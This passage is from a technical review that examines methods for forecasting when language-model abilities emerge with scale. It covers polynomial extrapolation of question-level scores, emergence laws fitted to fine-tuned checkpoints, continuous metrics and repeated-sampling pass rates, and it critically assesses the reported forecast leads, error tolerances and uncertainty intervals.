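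Some general mathematics helps to explain why the degree matters more at lower cutoffs. Take two polynomials of degree n that differ by at most δ anywhere in the fitted range. Outside that range they can differ by as much as

δ × cosh(n × arccosh(x)),

where x is the distance from the middle of the fitted range to the point being forecast, divided by half the width of the range. Suppose the smallest model in the fit is at M = −1 and the forecast is for M = 1.9, a little above the MMLU threshold. The largest possible difference, as a multiple of δ, is then as follows.

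| Cutoff | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 25 |
| M = 1.3 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 68 |
| M = 1.1 | 5.2 | 17 | 171 |

Two curves of degree 5 that agree to within 0.01 up to M = 1.5 can be 0.25 apart at M = 1.9. If they agree only up to M = 1.1, they can be 1.7 apart there, which is more than the score's whole range. These are worst cases, and averaging with the hard group halves the effect on the forecast, but they show that small irregularities among the fitted models can determine where a degree-5 curve goes beyond them. Lower-degree curves are steadier, but they may be too stiff to follow the real trend, as degree 3 may have been on Persian-QA.

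These leads could be overstated. Wu and Lo grouped the questions by difficulty, which depends on which models the forecaster averages over. They do not say whether they sorted the questions again when they lowered the cutoff. If they kept the original groups, the removed models still influenced the forecast through the sorting.

### How much the test supports

With degree 5 on MMLU, the forecast failed at M = 1.3, so the least sufficient cutoff must be above 1.3. The result at 1.1 does not change this, because every cutoff above the least sufficient one must also work. If that failure was typical, this version of the method gives a lead of less than 1.6× on MMLU. The test does not locate the least sufficient cutoff for the versions that worked at both lower cutoffs either, because Wu and Lo did not go low enough to find where those forecasts fail.

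The successes also can't be checked against a particular error tolerance. Slice-and-Sandwich predicts a curve of accuracy against compute, and Wu and Lo judged the curves from plots instead of reading a predicted threshold off each one and measuring its error. That error matters because the leads are short. To beat a rule that ignores the scores, the method would have to predict the threshold to within a factor of about 1.6 at a lead of 2.5×, and about 1.26 at a lead of 1.6×. Unlike that rule, the forecasts also predict how accuracy rises after the onset, which is what the plots mainly show.

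Wu and Lo placed the thresholds by eye with the larger models in view, so the thresholds are also too uncertain for such fine distinctions. If the rise on MMLU really begins at M = 1.3 instead of 1.5, the longest lead on that test shrinks from 2.5× to 1.6×. Some of the fitted models may also have been slightly above chance already. Under the earlier assumptions for a typical sigmoid, a rise in accuracy can be detected on the full MMLU at about 2.5 times less compute than the visible onset, and the lowest cutoff is no further below the onset than that.

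Knowing the threshold also helped because, in all three tests, a rise was coming soon after the cutoff and the polynomials had degrees that could produce one. A method that tends to predict an early rise will look good on such tests, but a forecaster with a new test does not know whether the rise will come at twice the cutoff, at fifty times the cutoff or not at all. Checking whether Slice-and-Sandwich can also predict a long wait would require fit sets that end far below the threshold, where the correct forecast is no rise for a while. Wu and Lo examined easy and hard questions on three tests without emergence, but this does not measure how often the full method wrongly predicts a rise.

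The mix of models also makes the test harder to interpret, because thresholds differ between the 19 families. These include Codegen, which was trained to write code, and XGLM, which was trained on many languages. A model's score on Persian-QA presumably depends on how much Persian was in its training text as well as on its total compute. If the larger models also tended to have better training text, the curves combine the effects of both. Removing the strongest models then changes the quality of the training text as well as the lead in compute.

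Three tests and two lowered cutoffs give six trials for each choice of polynomial, which is few for a claim about reliability. Even if all six succeeded, the method's true success rate could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials also share most of their models, so they provide less evidence than six independent trials would. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) repeats the claim that the method beats sigmoid fits, but it relies on the original experiments.

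The cutoff test supports a narrower claim. On three tests, a suitable polynomial fitted to the answers of models with 1.6 to 2.5 times less compute than the visible onset often continued into the rise. At the growth rates given earlier, a 2.5× lead gives about seven months of warning, or three to five if better algorithms also lower the thresholds.

### Hard-Lift and tasks without answer options

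Wu and Lo also describe a simpler method called Hard-Lift, which forecasts from the hard questions alone and raises their curve to the level of the whole test. The hard questions start to improve before the threshold, so the fit set already contains part of the upturn, and the forecaster does not need a curve of degree 5 to supply a second rise on the easy questions. But the forecast depends on this one group having begun to recover. At a low enough cutoff, the hard questions are still getting worse, and their scores give no indication of when they will improve. The hardest tenth of Persian-QA has only a weak upturn in any case, since its scores stay nearly flat after their initial fall.

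They advise forecasters to run several methods in parallel instead of trusting one. Here, a disagreement between degree 3 and degree 5, or between Slice-and-Sandwich and Hard-Lift, would show the forecaster that the fit set does not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all these variants use the same models and similar groups of questions, so they can be wrong together.

The method is also largely limited to multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write an answer that exactly matches a reference, there is no short list of options whose probabilities can be compared. The forecaster needs another continuous score that separates easy questions from hard ones and closely follows the final measure of success. Wu and Lo tried this on some string-match tasks, got weak results, and left the search for a suitable score to future work.

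## How much earlier does fine-tuning small models reveal the threshold?

A model that scores at chance on a task can often do better after fine-tuning, which is a little extra training on examples of that task. Fine-tuning gives the forecaster a second signal from models below the threshold, including on tasks where models must write out an answer. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, measured how the threshold moved, and worked backwards to estimate the threshold without fine-tuning. They report leads of 1.9× to 4.3×. The longer leads are less certain than they look, because one holds only if we ignore a failed forecast at a higher cutoff, and the error the researchers allowed is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute.

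### How fine-tuning moves the threshold

Researchers usually test a pretrained model with a few-shot prompt, which shows it a few solved examples before the question and leaves its parameters unchanged. Snell and colleagues set out to predict the threshold for few-shot prompts using OpenLLaMA V1, a public series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Its developers also released checkpoints from earlier in training.

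Plotted against pretraining loss, few-shot scores follow the bent line described earlier, with the bend at the threshold E. The scores of fine-tuned models have the same shape, but the bend comes at a higher loss, so weaker models show the ability. Fine-tuning on more examples moves the bend to a still higher loss. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, fine-tuning on the full training set moved the bend so far that even the earliest checkpoint had a loss below it.

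Models of different sizes also scored about the same when they had the same loss, both with few-shot prompts and after fine-tuning, so Snell and colleagues could use checkpoints from a single training run as their fit set.

They describe the movement of the threshold with an equation they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants to be estimated. C is the threshold at D = 1, where the logarithm is zero and the shift disappears. Putting E(D) into the bent line gives

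score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B the floor and A the slope, as before. To forecast the few-shot threshold, Snell and colleagues set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which is five for MMLU. In effect, they assume that fine-tuning on five examples would move the threshold about as little as showing the model five examples.

The exact value of D at this last step hardly affects the forecast. If α is 3, for example, five examples produce only about 2% of the shift that 300 examples produce, so the forecast is very close to C whether D is one, five or ten. The forecasts in the experiments were similarly insensitive to D.

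The value of α matters much more. Suppose the bend is at 1.99 nats after fine-tuning on 300 examples and at 2.49 nats after 7,000. Many values of α let the law fit both measurements, but they imply different few-shot thresholds: 1.65 nats if α is 2, 1.80 if it is 3, and 1.88 if it is 4. A forecaster therefore needs scores after fine-tuning on several amounts of data. The smallest amounts are usually the most useful because they are closest to the few-shot case, but if they are too small, even the best checkpoint in the fit set will still score at chance. In these experiments the smallest useful amounts were often a few hundred examples.

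### Fitting the law

Snell and colleagues fit A, B, k, α and C to all the scores together, rather than locating the bend for each amount of data separately. They minimise the squared error, giving more weight to smaller amounts of data. Because every amount shares the same slope, an amount with only one or two scores above the floor still helps to locate the bends. The joint fit also assumes that fine-tuning moves the bend sideways without making the rise steeper or shallower.

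Another constant can raise the floor for fine-tuned models, to account for simple habits they learn from fine-tuning, such as giving the most common answer, that improve their scores without giving them the ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6%. The constant also lets the forecaster include the small models' few-shot scores in the fit, but this improved the forecasts only slightly, as expected, because those scores are all close to chance.

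The method requires many fine-tuning runs. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full training set and on two random samples of each smaller size, for a total of 78 runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, not counting the search for good training settings. Each run takes little compute compared with pretraining. Even at a thousand tokens per question, one pass through the 14,042 MMLU questions used for fine-tuning would take about 14 million tokens, while pretraining took a trillion.

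### The forecasts on four tasks

The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CoLA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. MMLU has no regular training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its validation questions. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and held out the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. To find the true threshold, they fitted a bent line to the few-shot scores of all three sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of that threshold.

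All four forecasts succeeded when the fit included every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint. Snell and colleagues then lowered the cutoff by removing the latest checkpoints one at a time. The table gives each forecast's error in nats, and an error above 0.1 counts as a failure. The compute figures use C ≈ 6ND with N = 3 billion parameters.

| Latest checkpoint in the fit | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
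|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 839 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
| 629 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| 419 billion | 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
| 210 billion | 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |

Snell and colleagues calculated the lead by dividing the compute of the earliest checkpoint past the threshold by the lowest compute cutoff that gave a successful forecast. On MMLU, the checkpoint used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and the cutoff was about 10^22. The leads were 4.3× on MMLU, 3.9× on GSM8K, 2.3× on CoLA and 1.9× on CommonsenseQA. At the growth rate of 5× per year given earlier, these leads give five to eleven months of warning, not accounting for better algorithms.

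The GSM8K lead depends on how we treat a failed forecast in the middle of the column. The forecast from 210 billion tokens succeeded, but the one from 419 billion missed by 0.110 nats. Snell and colleagues attribute this to noise because the error is only just over the limit. They may be right, but a cutoff counts as the least sufficient one only if every higher cutoff also works, so the GSM8K cutoff moves from 210 billion tokens to 629 billion. The lead then falls to 3.9 × 210/629, or about 1.3×.

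Even 1.3× may be an overestimate. Snell and colleagues mention that three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints are already past the true GSM8K threshold, although they score below 3%. If the loss fell steadily during training, these are the last three, starting at 629 billion tokens. The highest cutoff below the threshold is then 419 billion, where the forecast failed, so the experiment shows no cutoff below the GSM8K threshold that was enough to forecast it. Snell and colleagues left all three checkpoints in the fit because a forecaster without the larger models would still have thought they were at chance.

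The CommonsenseQA result depends heavily on the counting rule. The forecast from 629 billion tokens missed by 0.102 nats. If it had been slightly more accurate, the rule would have given a lead of about 3×, even though the forecast from 839 billion tokens missed by almost 1 nat.

### The number and spacing of checkpoints

Removing the latest checkpoints lowers the cutoff, but it also leaves fewer checkpoints to fit. On MMLU, the fit that ends at 419 billion tokens has only three checkpoints, and the next has two, fewer than Snell and colleagues say a bent line requires. Those fits may have failed because they had too few checkpoints rather than because the checkpoints were too weak. On GSM8K, the fit began with eight checkpoints, compared with six on MMLU, and four remained at the lowest cutoff.

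A separate test removed early checkpoints. The first four rows below all have the trillion-token checkpoint as their latest, so they differ only in the number and range of checkpoints. The last two rows each keep three well-spaced checkpoints by taking every other one of the final six, starting from either the first or the second.

| Checkpoints in the fit | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
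| Last 6 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Last 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.130 | 1.165 |
| Last 4 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.734 |
| Last 3 | 0.013 | 0.159 | 0.039 | 0.986 |
| Every other one (even) | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 1.663 |
| Every other one (odd) | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.224 | 0.037 |

The MMLU forecast needed only three checkpoints, but the CommonsenseQA forecast usually failed with fewer than six. This is probably because the early checkpoints show where the scores of fine-tuned models begin to rise. On some tasks, even the earliest of the original six checkpoints was well past that point after fine-tuning on the full data, so Snell and colleagues had to add up to three earlier ones to see the flat part of the curve. The fit set for this method therefore needs models weak enough to remain at the floor after fine-tuning, and its largest model must also be large enough.

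The random choice of fine-tuning examples also affected the results. Snell and colleagues repeated the forecasts with only one of the two samples at each size. Three of the four forecasts from the first sample failed, with errors of 0.244 on MMLU, 0.179 on CoLA and 1.557 on CommonsenseQA. All four from the second sample succeeded, with errors of at most 0.073. The checkpoints and amounts of data were the same both times. A forecaster who draws only one sample could get either result, so a cutoff that worked once may work less than nine times in ten.

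Removing some of the data amounts had mixed effects. Without the three smallest, the forecast for CommonsenseQA was wrong by 0.988 nats and the one for CoLA by 1.513, which fits the argument that small amounts are the most informative. But the MMLU and GSM8K forecasts became more accurate without them. MMLU's error rose to 1.017 nats when the two largest amounts were removed instead. Four tasks are too few to tell which pattern a new one will follow, so the safest plan is to cover a wide range of amounts and draw at least two samples of each size.

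### How much compute is 0.1 nats?

The success criterion allows an error of 0.1 nats, while a lead is a ratio of compute, so comparing them requires knowing how much more compute it takes to lower the loss by 0.1 nats. Snell and colleagues report losses for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which were all trained on 2 trillion tokens. The loss is 1.675 nats for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.575 nats for the 34-billion-parameter model. A difference of 0.1 nats therefore corresponds to about 2.6 times as much compute, which is more than the reported leads on CoLA and CommonsenseQA.

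This conversion is only a rough guide, because LLaMA 2 was trained on different text and the rate changes with the loss. *ggml versions of OpenLLaMa 3B*, a user's upload of the 3-billion-parameter model, provides a rough check on OpenLLaMA itself. It lists scores on Wikipedia text after 600 billion and 1 trillion training tokens, which imply that the loss fell by 0.084 nats while compute grew by a factor of 1.7. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes about 1.8× as much compute. This estimate uses a different test text and only the last part of one training run, so the true figure for these experiments could well be higher or lower.

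With a tolerance this wide, even the no-skill rule described earlier can easily succeed. That rule always predicts a threshold 0.1 nats below the loss of the best model in the fit set, so it succeeds whenever the true threshold is less than 0.2 nats below that loss. By the LLaMA 2 conversion, 0.2 nats corresponds to about 6.8× in compute, more than any of the reported leads.

The rule would have succeeded on MMLU at the cutoff that gave the 4.3× lead. The checkpoint at 629 billion tokens had passed the GSM8K threshold of 1.984 nats but not the MMLU threshold of 1.814, so its loss was between the two. Subtracting 0.1 gives a forecast between 1.714 and 1.884, which is within 0.1 of the MMLU threshold. The same is true of CoLA and CommonsenseQA at their lowest successful cutoffs. On these three tasks, coming within 0.1 nats does not show that the emergence law has any skill.

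The size of the errors is better evidence. For each reported lead, the next table converts the error into compute at the LLaMA 2 rate and compares the lead with the one a no-skill rule could achieve at the same accuracy. The no-skill lead is the square of the error factor, as explained at the start.

| Task | Reported lead | Error in nats | Error in compute | Lead without skill at that accuracy |
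|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 0.076 | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 0.044 | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 0.026 | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 0.003 | 1.03× | 1.06× |

By this measure, the forecasts for CoLA and CommonsenseQA were much more accurate than their leads required, so the fine-tuned models' scores probably contained information about the threshold. The MMLU forecast, which had the longest lead, did no better than the no-skill rule. It would look better at the OpenLLaMA rate, where the last column for MMLU falls to about 2.5×. The GSM8K result looks good only at the cutoff of 210 billion tokens. At 629 billion, where the stricter count puts the cutoff, the error was 0.087 nats and the lead was at most 1.3×. The comparison also slightly favours the law, because the tolerance was set after each error was known.

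### Were the forecasts confident?

Wu and Lo asked for a cutoff that allows a confident prediction, so a forecast should come with a reliable uncertainty range. Snell and colleagues calculated this range in two ways. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many possible sets of constants for the law, favouring those that fit the scores well. The bootstrap refits the law to 1,000 random resamples of the scores. The table shows the middle 90% of each method's predicted thresholds when the fit includes every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint.

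| Task | True threshold | Best estimate | 90% interval, MCMC | 90% interval, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.818 to 1.871 |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.978 to 2.036 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.738 to 1.798 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.723 to 1.863 |

The true thresholds for MMLU and CoLA both fall outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals were reliable and the tasks independent, two or more misses out of four would happen only about 5% of the time. Four tasks are too few to measure precisely how reliable the intervals are, but these results give little reason to trust the stated 90%, especially since they come from the highest cutoff, where forecasting should be easiest.

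Of the two misses, MMLU emerged slightly later than predicted, at a lower loss, and CoLA emerged earlier. The CoLA error of 0.064 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute at the LLaMA 2 rate. Emergence earlier than predicted is the worse error for anyone who relies on the forecast as a warning.

The intervals are probably too narrow because both methods assume that the emergence law has the right form, and neither accounts for the possibility that a second pretraining run would have a different threshold. The width of the MCMC interval also depends on the sampler's temperature setting. Snell and colleagues found the sampler extremely unstable without adjusting the temperature, so they chose the highest temperature at which the most probable prediction still agreed with the best fit. This choice does not ensure that a 90% interval contains the truth 90% of the time.

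At lower cutoffs, a prediction could also be wrong despite a narrow interval. With the CommonsenseQA cutoff at 629 billion tokens, the errors of the middle 90% of MCMC samples ran from 0.098 to 0.104 nats. A forecaster could not have told from the interval that the prediction was about 0.1 nats off.

The worst failures are easier to spot. The CoLA forecast at a cutoff of 419 billion tokens missed the threshold of 1.833 nats by 2.217. The predicted threshold was either about 4.05 nats, which the checkpoints had passed long before, or below zero, which is impossible for a loss. A forecaster can reject either answer without knowing the true threshold. Errors of 0.1 or 0.2 nats can't be caught this way, and at the LLaMA 2 rate they mean missing the compute by a factor of 2.6 to 6.8.

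### A forecast for harder programming problems

All four abilities appear in models far weaker than the best ones available when Snell and colleagues wrote. They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With a few-shot prompt, the largest model solved only 0.16% of the problems at the first attempt. Fine-tuning again moved the bend towards weaker models.

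The law predicted a few-shot threshold of 1.361 nats, about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. To translate this into model size, Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the LLaMA 2 models,

L(N) = 1.594 × N^(−0.089) + 0.408,

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the training text stays at 2 trillion tokens. A loss of 1.361 nats corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, or 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This would be a lead of 4.6× over the largest fitted model. The 90% interval runs from 244 to 509 billion parameters with MCMC and from 225 to 830 billion with the bootstrap.

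Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters, so nobody has tested the prediction on that series. Later models trained on different text could not test it either, since the threshold is specific to one series. Snell and colleagues note that Meta reportedly did not optimise the LLaMA 2 training text for code, and a series trained on more code might reach its threshold sooner.

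If the missing model did exist, the criterion of 0.1 nats would be very easy to meet. According to the scaling law, any threshold between about 105 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters would count as a success. The curve is so flat at this size that 0.1 nats corresponds to more than a factor of three in compute, compared with a factor of 2.6 between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models. A fixed tolerance in nats therefore allows a larger error in compute as models improve. Forecasters working near the frontier would do better to set their tolerance in compute.

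The fit also relied on only three models, and in the OpenLLaMA experiments, 4 of the 12 forecasts made from three checkpoints failed. The APPS result shows that the threshold moves in the expected way on a harder task and with larger models, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the forecast is.

### Why fine-tuning might reveal a later ability

The method works only if the effect of fine-tuning on a small model is related to the effect of further pretraining. Snell and colleagues compared several kinds of adaptation on MMLU to see which ones matter. Removing the five examples from the prompt did not noticeably move the threshold. Neither did prefix tuning, which keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a short sequence of artificial inputs to place before the question. Prefix tuning did improve models already past the threshold.

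Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), by contrast, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning. LoRA changes the model's weight matrices but restricts each change to a simple pattern. Even rank 1, the most restricted version, produced the shift, although it limits the change to a whole matrix to the product of one column of numbers and one row. Snell and colleagues conclude that the shift may require changing the parameters, though prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might also produce one. Their prefix had a length of only eight, and longer ones made training unstable, so a better form of prompt tuning might have worked too.

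Fine-tuning may speed up a change that pretraining would have made later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Some evidence suggests that existing mechanisms play a role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, cites a finding that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a function together. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that putting learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint could make an ability appear there. A model that performs at chance may therefore have most of what it needs but lack one essential part.

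The shift from fine-tuning should help predict the few-shot threshold if fine-tuning strengthens what pretraining would eventually supply, but it may help very little if fine-tuning teaches a shortcut that works only on one test. Scores on that test alone do not distinguish the two cases, so a forecaster could also test the fine-tuned models on questions of the same kind from another source.

### Where the method may not carry over

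The main evidence comes from one series of models, with a partial check on a second. OpenLLaMA V2 differs from V1 in its training text and tokenizer, so Snell and colleagues compared the two by their loss on C4, a separate collection of web text. They correctly predicted that V2 would reach the MMLU threshold at a higher loss, and so earlier. The predicted thresholds were 2.311 nats for V2 and 2.254 for V1, while the true values were 2.318 and 2.226. A developer choosing between two training texts only needs to know which will reach the threshold at a higher loss, and that is easier to predict than the exact position of either threshold.

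Snell and colleagues warn that the law may not transfer to other architectures, or to models trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. In those cases, two models with the same pretraining loss may have different abilities, so the method would no longer be able to rely on loss to predict them. They also consider a 4× lead far short of what high-stakes decisions may require, since OpenAI reported extrapolating over a factor of 1,000 in compute for GPT-4 on a task where its small models were already above chance.

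*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists emergence laws among existing approaches to forecasting, along with loss thresholds and finer metrics. This citation does not show whether the law works on other models, and the leads discussed here still come from the original experiments.

The method also needs training examples. Several hundred are easy to find for school mathematics, but examples of a dangerous ability may not exist or may be too harmful to collect. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning on a limited set of examples to be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as planning and carrying out a long series of steps as an agent. If fine-tuning fails to move the threshold, the small models stay at chance even after fine-tuning, and the forecaster gets no additional signal to extrapolate.

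## Do finer metrics and more sampling make smaller models enough?

A forecaster can also look for signs of progress in small models without fine-tuning them, either by using a continuous metric or by sampling thousands of answers to each question. These finer measurements can show steady improvement well below the emergence threshold when a model must write out an answer that is hard to guess. They help much less on multiple-choice tests like MMLU, where the finer scores are often as flat as accuracy.

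### How a metric can make steady progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many abilities look emergent because of how researchers score them. Their main example is a task that requires an exact answer several tokens long. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability

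accuracy ≈ p^L.

A researcher could instead use token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need correcting. It averages about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
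| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Going from 30% to 50% removes as many errors as going from 70% to 90%, but it raises accuracy by only 3 points rather than 42.

The probability p tends to rise smoothly with scale because it equals e^(−loss), and the loss per token follows a scaling law. Suppose the rise in accuracy becomes visible at 5%. A model reaches that point when p is 55% for a 5-token answer and 94% for a 50-token answer. A forecaster who can extrapolate p can therefore predict the onset from models whose accuracy is close to zero. The tokens of a real answer are not independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that treating them as independent still reproduces the shape of published emergence curves.

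"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from the choice of metric and from using too few test questions. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model, while token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above zero. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a public collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

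These results show that a metric can create an apparent threshold, but not that every threshold comes from the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that. The GPT-3 evidence is also coarse. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a sharp turn between them would not show up on either metric. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't try to predict the largest model's score from the smaller models' scores.

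### Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict

On a multiple-choice test, the probability of the right option does not settle whether the model answers correctly, because the answer also depends on how the model divides the rest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how much information each step of the scoring loses. They used five model families and twelve tests, and started from the log-probability that a model gives to the right option among everything it could write. From there, the scoring takes three steps:

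1. Convert the log-probability into a probability.
2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options.
3. Mark the answer correct if the right option has the highest share.

For each question, they measured how strongly each step's result correlates with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. The first step preserves the ranking of the models, so it does not lower a rank-based correlation. The second step cut that share to about 40%, and the third cut it further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost in the second step.

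The loss of predictability comes from the wrong options. Their probability tends to rise with that of the right option, but it can vary by several orders of magnitude when the right option's probability is the same. Averaging over many questions does not cancel this variation, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them was competing with the right option.

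A forecaster therefore has to trade smoothness against closeness to accuracy, as Wu and Lo did when they chose their version of the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they do not know whether such trends can be extrapolated. They report correlations rather than forecasts, so their results do not show how far ahead an ability can be predicted.

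### Sampling until the model succeeds

For written answers, a forecaster can keep the original metric and measure it more precisely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version of this PassUntil. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a random answer to a question, check it, and repeat until r answers have passed. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stop after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the task.
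2. Estimate the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts.
3. Repeat for every question and every model.
4. Fit the curve PU = exp(−c × N^(−α)), where PU is the pass rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants.
5. Extend the curve to a larger model.

The curve follows from the same reasoning as the exact-match formula. If the loss on each answer token falls towards zero as a power of N, the probability of the whole answer has this form. Plotting log(−log PU) against log N then gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

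The number of attempts needed to see a success rises as the pass rate falls. If a model passes with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, n must be about 3/p, so a pass rate of 10^(−4) takes about 30,000 attempts. One success only shows that the rate is not zero. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or about a million attempts at this pass rate.

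This sampling still takes much less compute than training, unless the pass rate is very low. HumanEval, one of the tests that Hu and colleagues used, has 164 programming problems. At 30,000 attempts per problem and, say, 200 tokens per attempt, a model would write about a billion tokens. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1% of its training compute. At a pass rate of 10^(−6), sampling would take about as much compute as training did. A forecaster who needs only the average pass rate can pool attempts across all the problems and use far fewer attempts in total.

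With r = 1, the estimate r/K is too high on average, because a lucky early success makes it very large. At a true rate of 10^(−4), the average estimate is about nine times too high. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

If the curve holds, repeated sampling could in principle detect an ability in models far below the threshold. Suppose a model at the threshold passes 5% of the time and α is 0.4, roughly the rate of improvement on one of the harder HumanEval problems. A model with a tenth of the parameters would then pass about 0.05% of the time, which developers could detect with a few thousand attempts. If they scale training tokens in proportion to parameters, as Hu and colleagues did, the smaller model needs a hundredth of the training compute.

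### How accurate were the PassUntil forecasts?

Hu and colleagues tested forecasts over a much smaller increase in compute. They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text, each with seven sizes from 0.036 to 2.45 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the six smaller models and predicted the pass rate of the largest. The largest model used 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 2.5 times the 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP used by the largest fitted model.

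They made each forecast in two ways. The first fits one curve to the average pass rate. The second fits a separate curve to each question, because a few easy questions can dominate the average. When small models never pass a question, the second method instead extrapolates the models' loss on the reference answer and converts it into a pass rate. The table gives the error of each forecast as a percentage of the true pass rate.

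| Task | True pass rate | Error, one curve for the average | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 6.0% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.3% | 21% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 8.7% | 19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues emphasise is the smallest of eight, and the others range from 1.7% to 21%. These errors are still small for such low pass rates.

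However, the experiment does not show that the method can predict an emergence threshold. On Date Understanding, which asks models to work out dates, and Emoji Movie, which asks them to name films from emojis, the largest model still passes less than 0.4% of the time. Each test has fewer than 50 questions, so ordinary scoring would probably show no success, and these forecasts are for models still on the flat part of the curve. Some HumanEval problems were already easy for the fitted models, the largest of which solved one in about 80% of attempts. The 2.5× is therefore the gap between the largest fitted model and the target, not how far ahead of a threshold the method can predict. Hu and colleagues did not lower the cutoff to see how much further ahead they could predict.

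They also found tasks that do not follow the fitted law. Eight BIG-Bench tasks ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as writing dates with exclamation marks between the numbers. On five of the eight, the pass rate grew faster and faster relative to the law. Extending the law from small models would therefore predict the ability too late, which is the more dangerous error for an early warning. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never passed, even in 100,000 attempts.

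Reasoning in several steps does not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the law, success on the whole task slows relative to the law, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and that one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. A curve with two circuits fits the data better, but this is weak support because the curve also has more adjustable constants. If this explanation is right, pass rates from models too small for the takeover reflect the slower-improving circuit, and more sampling will not correct the forecast.

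PassUntil also requires that guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test, more sampling only gives a more precise measure of how often guesses succeed. Guesses can also succeed when answers are written. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which small models produced by accident about as often as large ones.

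### Emergence that survives a continuous metric

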